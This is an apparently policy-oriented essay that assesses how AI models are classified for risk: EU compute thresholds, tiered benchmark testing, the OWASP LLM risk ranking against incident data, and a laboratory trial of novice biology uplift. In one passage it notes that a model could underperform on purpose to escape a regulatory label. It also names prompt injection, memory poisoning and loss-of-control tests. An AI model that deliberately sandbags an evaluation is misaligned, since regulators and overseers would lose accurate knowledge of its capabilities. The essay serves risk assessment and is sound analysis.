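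Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability partly because developers can improve a finished model with little extra compute. In one study that Erben and colleagues cite, further training on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as the original training.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 set a new record on the index, although Epoch judged that it probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. In September 2025 xAI's Grok 4 had the largest compute estimate that Epoch had published, but no Grok model had set a record on the index by June 2026.

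These cases are weaker evidence against the EU threshold than they may seem. A model can miss a record by a single point, so Grok 4's absence from the list does not show that it was weak for its compute. All three models probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the EU presumption would cover them all regardless of their order.

The correlation between training compute and capability tends to shrink when the models compared used similar amounts of compute. A 100,000-fold difference in compute usually outweighs any difference in data or training methods, but a twofold difference often does not. Compute therefore indicates reasonably well whether a model is anywhere near the frontier, but it is a poor guide to which frontier model is the most capable.

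The index measures general ability, but a compute threshold in a law about systemic risk also relies on compute being correlated with *dangerous* abilities. Better next-token prediction and higher average benchmark scores do not establish that correlation, and Erben and colleagues describe the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as poorly understood. A direct test would measure, across many models, how compute correlates with a dangerous ability such as building software exploits. This would require reliable compute figures, and outsiders have no estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026.

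### How a fixed threshold drifts

If reaching a certain level of capability takes 10²⁵ operations today, and training methods become three times more efficient every year, then in three years the same capability will take 10²⁵/3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ operations, which is less than 4% of the original compute. A developer could then reach that capability without the presumption of systemic risk applying.

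The true rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. Starting from 10²⁵ operations, their estimates imply the following:

| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
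| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²² |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 25, so a regulator who wanted the threshold to match a constant level of capability would not know how far to lower it. More data will be hard to get because, according to Erben and colleagues, efficiency experiments at the largest scales are prohibitively expensive.

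From 2018 to 2024, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it by 64 to 125 over three years. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are well behind the leaders. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10²⁵ operations at three dates up to August 2026, and their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 across those dates. They recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B would then no longer fall under the presumption.

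Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the label. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. But if a model can help someone make a weapon, a model trained three years later with less compute and the same ability is just as dangerous, even if much better models exist by then. This is a reason to lower the threshold, unless society has become better at defending itself. Erben and colleagues would rely mainly on other rules to deal with older capabilities as they spread, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

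They also say that compute thresholds would stop working altogether if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through further training that needs little compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. GPT-5 apparently set its record with less compute than GPT-4.5 used, which may be an early sign of it, but a single model isn't enough to establish a trend.

### Compute as a first filter

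In its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), the AI developer Cohere argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab at the time, made a similar case in a separate paper. Bommasani and colleagues list several weaknesses of training-compute thresholds. Models for text, images and other media use very different amounts of compute. Newer systems do more of their computation when they answer a question, which a training figure leaves out. The figure also doesn't reflect how developers distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. They conclude that governments should not use compute thresholds alone.

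Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, nevertheless consider compute the most suitable metric at present for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. (Heim is also a co-author of the study by Erben and colleagues, so the two works are not independent support for the same view.)

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues say that if governments use compute thresholds at all, these may work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much should follow from crossing the threshold.

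A first filter needs high sensitivity, because any dangerous models it misses may never be tested. It can tolerate low precision, because later tests will clear the harmless models it flags. Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would reduce unnecessary assessments, at the risk of missing more of the dangerous models.

The EU threshold serves only partly to select models for evaluation. Developers must evaluate models above it, but their other duties apply whatever the evaluation finds, unless they rebut the presumption. Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold need not be perfect because the Commission can designate models the threshold misses. This safeguard works only if the Commission or its scientific panel notices those models.

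Training compute is also hard to verify in practice because developers calculate their own. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may have little effect when companies alone decide whether it covers them, as happened with an earlier AI policy in New York. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This check would also flag developers with better training methods, and it becomes less useful as the link between compute and capability weakens.

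### The proposal for tiered testing

The JRC has published other outside studies on how test results could help classify models. Like the study by Erben and colleagues, they do not represent the Commission's position.

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose judging whether a model has high-impact capabilities by its combined score on benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A model would count as having them if its score reached that of a reference model. The worked example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, but the regulator would choose the reference and could update it every six months. They weight the benchmarks by principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. In an earlier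 study that they build on, three such combinations explained 97% of the variation. They consider the combined score potentially more robust than a compute figure, but want it to be part of a broader assessment and leave open whether it is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk.

The combined score would reflect improvements from better data and training methods, which a compute figure misses. But a developer could avoid the label by making its model underperform on purpose, whereas staying under a compute threshold requires training with less compute.

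Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, adds tests of harmful behaviour and divides the testing into two tiers. In the first, all general-purpose models would take relatively cheap capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored below a set level and raised no warning signs would generally need no further safety testing. The rest would move to a second tier of more expensive tests for specific dangers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis would also take the second-tier tests, however weak its general abilities.

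Vanschoren argues for safety tests because a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. The first tier only partly allows for this, because it has no test for weapons or cyber risks. A mediocre general-purpose model with unusual knowledge of pathogens could therefore pass, unless its developer had declared a sensitive use.

Suitable tests are also scarce. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, all of which are relevant to loss of control.

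Even with better tests, a regulator would have to wait for a trained model before classifying it. A compute estimate can still give advance notice, much like the preliminary risk tier that Caputo and colleagues propose. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers first notify the authorities when they finalise their compute plans, typically three to four weeks before training begins, and send more details after training.

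## Expert rankings and use-based tiers against recorded incidents

A compute threshold applies before anyone uses a model. Once people use AI systems, public databases record some of the resulting harm, and researchers can compare those records with earlier judgements of risk. Two such judgements are security experts' ranking of risks and the EU AI Act's "high-risk" tier, which depends on what a system is for.

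### How the OWASP comparison worked

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a Top 10 list of security risks in software built on large language models. Companies use it to decide which defences to build and what to test. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the expert vote for the 2026 edition with a large collection of incidents. About 29 practitioners voted by scoring 20 candidate risks for importance. Ten came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that OWASP merged into broader entries.

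Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and obtained usable labels for 6,639. Of the labelled records, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities (CVE, GitHub's security advisories and OSV), which they searched for AI-related keywords. The other 342 came from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI, which mostly summarises news reports. "Incident" is a loose term for the vulnerability records, about 95% of the labelled total, because they describe flaws that may never have hurt anyone.

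Three language models read each record separately and assigned it to one of the 20 entries or marked it as out of scope. Since the models make mistakes, Lambros and Wilson estimated the precision and sensitivity of the labels for each entry and corrected the counts. In its simplest form, such a correction is

true count ≈ labelled count × precision / sensitivity

If the models give 100 records a label, 80% of those labels are correct, and the models found half of the records that should have it, the true count is about 100 × 0.80/0.50 = 160. Lambros and Wilson used a Bayesian version of this calculation, which gives each entry a range of plausible ranks.

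The corrections are based on weak evidence. The labels' precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in the databases of text that models search. A single reviewer, who co-wrote the paper, labelled the 1,200 records used as the answer key. Before seeing the models' answers, the reviewer disagreed with their consensus on 75% of the records. After seeing them, the reviewer disagreed on only 46% (553 records), and so apparently switched to the models' answer in about 350 cases. Nobody checked the precision of the labels on the AIAAIC records, so the calculation assumed an average of 50%. It also assumed a sensitivity of about 1% for 16 of the 20 entries. At those values, one labelled news report would count as about 50 incidents.

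Lambros and Wilson compared 17 entries and excluded three as unmeasurable: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption (attacks that run up a system's computing costs). Nearly all the records for each excluded entry came from only one of the two groups, vulnerability databases or AIAAIC, and the method needs both to estimate how many cases it is missing.

### Weak agreement or a weak test?

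The weighted κ between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses. The interval is too wide to show whether the rankings agree moderately well or no better than chance, although Lambros and Wilson conclude that they agree only weakly. κ also can't show which ranking is the better guide, because there is no outside criterion to compare them with.

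Seventeen entries are probably too few for a precise estimate. As a rough guide, the 90% interval for an ordinary correlation of 0.20 would exclude zero only with about 70 entries or more. The incident ranks are also very noisy, which tends to hide agreement. Most of their ranges span ten or more positions. When the researchers applied the same categories to a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, they reproduced only 26% of the label assignments.

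Lambros and Wilson also call the expert ranking "robust" because four language models, including the three that had labelled the corpus, each relabelled the answer-key records and none did better than the original classifier. But this tested the incident labels and has no bearing on whether the experts were right. Their final ranking gives the vote three-quarters of the weight, so the incidents could not have changed it much. Both authors help to run the OWASP list, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

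### Where experts and incidents differ most

Leaks of sensitive information came near the top of both rankings. The five largest disagreements were these, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Risk | What it involves | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent memory poisoning | Planting harmful content in what an agent remembers between sessions | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
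| MCP tool exploitation | Attacks through a common standard for connecting models to tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | False or misleading output | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised abuse | Deliberate use of AI to harm others | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Only for prompt injection and misinformation do the two ranges fail to overlap, so these are the firmest disagreements.

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low among the incidents because developers actively defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public. If so, the incident count measures the risk that remains after those defences, while the experts may have ranked the risk as it would be without them. A company deciding whether to keep its defences would then need the experts' ranking.

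The databases may also miss prompt injection. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories about language-model software and found mostly familiar coding flaws, such as code and command injection. If a hostile prompt makes an application run an attacker's code, the advisory may record only the coding flaw. Some attacks never appear in an advisory. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and the vendors' policies covered flaws in models, including prompt injection, less consistently.

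For misinformation, Lambros and Wilson point to the many deepfakes in AIAAIC and to overlapping categories. A political deepfake could count as misinformation, as weaponised abuse or as an attack that uses video to get past a safety filter. They explain the 863 records of weaponised abuse in a similar way, but AIAAIC supplied only 342 labelled records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from the vulnerability databases. The deepfakes in AIAAIC therefore cannot explain most of the weaponised abuse records.

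Memory poisoning and MCP attacks are new, and the experts may have anticipated them. OWASP could test this explanation by comparing the 2026 vote with incidents from the next two years. If memory poisoning remained rare while companies widely used agents with memory, the experts' fourth-place ranking for it would look too high, provided that the databases could capture such attacks.

### What incident records miss

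A harm enters a database only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI system and reports it, and an editor or a search then finds it. Suppose two kinds of harm each occur 1,000 times, but 10% of the first kind and 1% of the second reach the database. The database will contain 100 cases of the first and 10 of the second, so a ranking based on it will wrongly place the first higher, however accurately researchers label the records.

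Press attention accounts for much of the difference. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents. About 30% of the incidents had a single report, while the most heavily covered had 151. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined 9,001 incidents from three databases and warn that such collections over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. Companies seldom report incidents themselves. The researchers could match 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, but the companies had reported only 33 of them there.

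Records also capture sudden harms better than slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion or growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. Trends over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news and volunteers' submissions: public interest in AI increases reporting, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine.

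Even a complete incident record would measure frequency, whereas the OWASP voters scored importance. A flaw that causes 100 incidents costing $1,000 each does less damage than one that causes two incidents costing $1 million each, so an expert can reasonably rank the second flaw higher. A list's purpose can also strongly affect which risks it includes. Allmendinger and colleagues found that company filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies write these filings for investors, who are much more likely to lose money from a product failure than from damage to public debate.

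*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers mention in their models' documentation with the risks in academic frameworks and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Malicious use made up 4% of developers' mentions, 17% of researchers' and 22% of incidents. Socioeconomic and environmental harm made up under 2%, 18% and 4% respectively. Rao and colleagues call the gap in malicious use a blind spot among experts, but they call the researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm forward-looking. Both readings are plausible, because fraud leaves victims who complain, unlike a slow decline in job quality, but they depend on this background knowledge and not on the counts. The developers' percentages are also less informative than they look, because about 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others and the comparison counted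 the copies.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk tier

The EU AI Act sorts AI applications into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) describes two ways a system can fall into the high-risk tier. It can be a product, or part of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to certify. It can also have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, though some systems with these uses are exempt.

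A system's use-based tier can be worked out without observing the system. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier received five facts about each imaginary system: the organisation's role, the field, the type of system, the input data and the intended use. None of these describes what the system has done, yet the classifier identified the high-risk class with an F1 score of 0.85. Real cases may be harder to classify.

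Under the EU AI Act, a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its use, unless an exception applies. It would remain high-risk even if repeated audits showed that it treats equally qualified people alike and never invents a qualification. *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024) gives chatbots as an example of the limited-risk tier, where the main duty is to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, an incident that Allmendinger and colleagues include in their data. One such reply does not establish a rate, but even a high measured rate would not by itself make a general chatbot high-risk. The model behind a chatbot may have separate duties if its training compute exceeds the Act's threshold.

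Lawmakers had practical reasons for classifying systems by purpose. Under the European Commission's original proposal, a high-risk system had to pass a conformity assessment before it entered the market, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). Developers therefore need to know which rules apply while they are still building the system, when they know its purpose but have no behaviour to record. Purpose also affects how much damage a mistake does. An error rate that is tolerable in a spam filter may be unacceptable in a system that decides who gets a loan.

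A system's behaviour becomes relevant after it is classified, because the duties attached to the tier include testing, record-keeping, human oversight and standards of accuracy. The label therefore determines who has to measure behaviour, much as a compute threshold can select models for evaluation. The Commission can revise the list of uses, but this changes the tier for a whole category of systems. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the Act relies on broad application areas and lacks a clear method for assessing risk in concrete situations. They propose using realistic scenarios to estimate the size of the risk in each case. This would distinguish a carefully designed hiring tool from a carelessly designed one, but developers would be less certain in advance which rules applied to them.

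### Incidents sorted by the Act's tiers

At least two projects have sorted recorded incidents by these tiers. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* places 5% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database in the unacceptable tier and 26% in the high-risk tier, leaving about 69% in neither. In another edition, the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 3% were in the unacceptable tier and 35% in the high-risk tier.

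A language model assigned these tiers from reports of the incidents. From spot checks, Mylius (2025), who developed the tool, estimated in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that its severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, but this estimate does not cover the tiers. The tiers may also be circular, because a model that has read about a serious injury may be more inclined to call the system high-risk. The larger RiskNet collection does not solve these problems, because Zhang and colleagues also used a model to assign tiers to all 54,386 incidents, and in tests it matched the experts' choice only 54% of the time.

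Even accurate shares would not show whether high-risk systems cause more incidents per system than others, because neither project reports how many systems of each tier are in use. If high-risk systems made up 10% of those in use and caused 26% of incidents, each would cause about three times as many incidents on average as other systems. If they made up 40%, each would cause about half as many.

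The shares do suggest that a tier based on intended use can miss deliberate misuse. About half of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository were intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was generating deepfake videos. A developer may intend a video generator for advertising or entertainment, and its tier stays the same even if someone else plans to use it for fraud.

Official reports will not make the comparison much easier. As Allmendinger and colleagues point out, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Providers of other systems have no such duty, except for those of the most powerful general-purpose models, which have separate reporting rules. High-risk systems could therefore dominate the official record even if they were no more dangerous than the rest. To compare the tiers fairly,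 regulators would need to monitor a sample of systems from each one and record how much people use them.

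## Biological risk levels against a laboratory trial with novices

No one has yet started an epidemic with advice from an AI model, so incident records are little help to developers deciding how strictly to guard against one. Developers base their biological risk labels mainly on written tests, planning exercises and specialists' opinions, none of which involves laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory and let half of them use the leading AI models.

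### "High", ASL-3 and CB-1

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic required them if a model reached a set capability level, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below that level. Opus 4 met the second condition. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan described the worry as a novice terrorist making a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. He said only that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out", not that Opus 4 was dangerous.

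OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code. It treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called this a precaution in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It then gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same label.

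For its 2026 models, Anthropic uses the levels CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (new weapons). It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September, it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5 and also treated that model as having CB-1 capabilities. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of the basic technical background that CB-1 assumes.

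For Opus 4, Anthropic drew on questions about virology and laboratory methods, trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and red-teaming, in which specialists probed the model for dangerous help. ChatGPT agent's scores had also risen. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that it answered four of ten questions correctly on one difficult biology test, against 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Ten questions can show that a model has improved, but they provide little evidence of what a beginner could do with its answers.

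The best-known written test in this field, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers laboratory troubleshooting. In early 2025 o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR (2026) by a co-leader of the laboratory trial. Developers had previously treated a score below the experts' as a reason to rule out serious risk. Anthropic cited its models' better scores as the reason for its ASL-3 decision, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific training.

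### The trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, so they resembled the people CB-1 describes. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

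The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end of the trial. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so refusals by those classifiers cannot explain the results. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals and equipment but no protocols.

The five tasks used harmless materials to represent parts of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, which matters because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. The researchers relaxed the success criterion for virus production after the sessions ended, but before they learned who was in which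 group.

Four people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five people without them. The table combines these results with the rates for each task from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

| | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
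|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059), and the group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than a P value of 0.025 would normally be, because the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and people who stayed to the end may differ from those who dropped out.

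Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, more people reached the step in the group with models. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has normally passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can persist through the whole sequence. An analysis that allowed for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

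### What nine completions can rule out

The trial could detect only a large effect on its main outcome. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would finish. Because only five people in the internet group finished, the group with models would have needed 13 completions, a rate 2.6 times as high, for a significant result. Two more completions in the group with models would have raised the ratio of its completion rate to the internet group's from 0.79 to 1.18.

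If AI models doubled the completion rate from 4% to 8%, the group with models would still have fewer completions than the other group in about one in ten trials of this size. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the internet group's completion rate, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need roughly 350 people in each group.

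The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24, which would mean that AI models badly hindered novices, to 2.62. In percentage points, it runs from a loss of 9.9 to a gain of 6.9. The data are therefore strong evidence against the gain of more than 21 points that the researchers had planned for. They are also evidence against any claim that mid-2025 models made novices three or more times as likely to finish, at least under these conditions.

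Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

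The estimate for the core tasks is above 1, even though fewer people completed them with AI models than without, because the calculation assumes that AI models have similar effects on different tasks. The more plentiful results from tasks such as cell culture therefore raise the estimate for the whole sequence. The assumption is reasonable, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial and the main outcome alone shows no sign of a benefit, so the 1.42 is best read as a guess at the size of a modest effect that may not exist.

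A modest gain on each task could compound over a long project. If AI models multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, the success rate for the whole sequence would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. The estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks shows no sign of such compounding. The group with models did slightly worse at cloning, which offset some of the gains elsewhere, and the tasks are probably not independent, since people who succeed at one tend to succeed at others.

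### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, its organisers contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 77 people to predict the outcome: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts. The last two columns of the table are based on these medians.

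| | Internet only | With models | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The predicted gains all exceed 6.9 points, the largest gain consistent with the trial, but the predicted ratios fall within the trial's interval for the ratio. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI models. They may have been right about how much the models help relative to the internet, although a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed. The virologists predicted the smallest relative benefit and were furthest from the actual success rates, because they expected nearly a third of beginners to succeed without AI.

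Parry and colleagues caution against concluding that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of viruses, because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI models and 5% without, the median was 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

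### Whether the result contradicts the labels

The precautionary labels for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were compatible with a wide range of outcomes, including no effect. The trial tested these labels only indirectly. Opus 4 is on the list of models that participants used, but ChatGPT agent is not. Anthropic's models together produced only about a quarter of the AI-generated text, and the trial cannot separate one developer's contribution from another's.

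Setting that aside, the observed counts are about 2.6 times as likely if AI models make no difference as they are if the models double the completion rate. A developer who had given a doubling a 20% probability, and otherwise expected no effect, should therefore have lowered it to about 9%. The safeguard in the earlier example, which prevents a loss 100 times its cost, was justified at any probability above 1%. The relevant probability is lower than 9%, because success at these tasks is not the same as making a weapon, but it would have to be about a ninth of that before the safeguard stopped being worthwhile.

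The trial would test the labels better if developers said how much help counts as "meaningful". If OpenAI's threshold for "High" were a threefold increase in beginners' success at tasks like these, the trial would be good evidence that mid-2025 models were below it. If the threshold were a 25% increase, a trial would need about 4,300 people in each group to detect it reliably, and nobody is likely to run one that large. TIME reported that Anthropic could relax the protections on Opus 4 if further testing showed that the model did not need them. The trial is some evidence of this, but the interval around its estimate still includes a doubling of beginners' success.

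### Why the written tests gave a different impression

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with and without AI models. Those with models were about four times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). We cannot compare this figure directly with the 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, because one measures correct answers and the other measures completed tasks. Still, the contrast is large, as when a drug greatly improves a surrogate endpoint but does much less for the patient. The computer-based study was also small, with 10 people from non-scientific fields answering the written questions and 47 with scientific backgrounds doing the programming tasks.

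Hands-on skill is the most obvious explanation for the contrast, but it fits the results for individual tasks poorly. Laboratory work does depend on movements and visual judgements that are hard to put into words, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But beginners did much better than expected at cell culture, which biologists had thought would be difficult because people usually learn it by watching someone experienced. It was also the core task with the clearest signs that AI models helped.

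Cloning depends more on planning and choosing the right materials, so language models should be able to help with it. Yet the models often gave wrong answers about sequences and materials. People who used them requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Part of the gap comes from errors in the models' knowledge, which a written test should in principle detect. The existing tests may have included the wrong questions, or the beginners may have asked questions that no test writer would.

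How novices use the models probably matters too. Specialists write most benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know which details are relevant or notice when an answer is wrong. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so the novices did not get all the help the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of people with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help show what has gone wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access also became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

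If this were the whole explanation, people who used the models more should have done better, but Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between use and success at cell culture. Their estimate was very imprecise, though, and people who struggled may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit. The essay for METR points out that novices may need longer than eight weeks to learn to use AI models well, and that other companies may take months to build useful tools around them. For both reasons, the trial could underestimate what a determined person would eventually achieve.

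The models have also changed since 2025. GPT-5 was available only towards the end of the trial, and none of the 2026 models with a CB-1 label existed. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems designed for biology that make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, which were one of the main weaknesses in the trial. So the trial is weak evidence on whether the labels on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.5 are right. It does give a reason to distrust written tests as the only basis for the labels, because the 2025 models also did extremely well on those tests.

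The trial's tasks are themselves proxies for building a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people attempt tasks separately instead of taking one product through the whole process. Someone building a weapon would face extra obstacles, any of which could stop them with or without advice. But they could also spend more than 156 hours on the project or work with others. Both differences affect the chance of success, but it is unclear whether they would make an AI model's advice more or less valuable.

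### Newer models and expert users

Hong and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies of AI assistance as rare and as very small, short or both. Nobody appears to have published a trial of novices using 2026 models. The forecasters' median prediction for the group with models was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI models have been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, so these figures may also prove too low.

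Another trial with novices would help to check CB-1 labels but not CB-2 labels, which concern much more skilled users. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but considered this much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The definition of CB-2 had recently changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But significant help for well-resourced attackers seems closer to the old description than to the new one, so the wording may have affected the label as much as any test result did.

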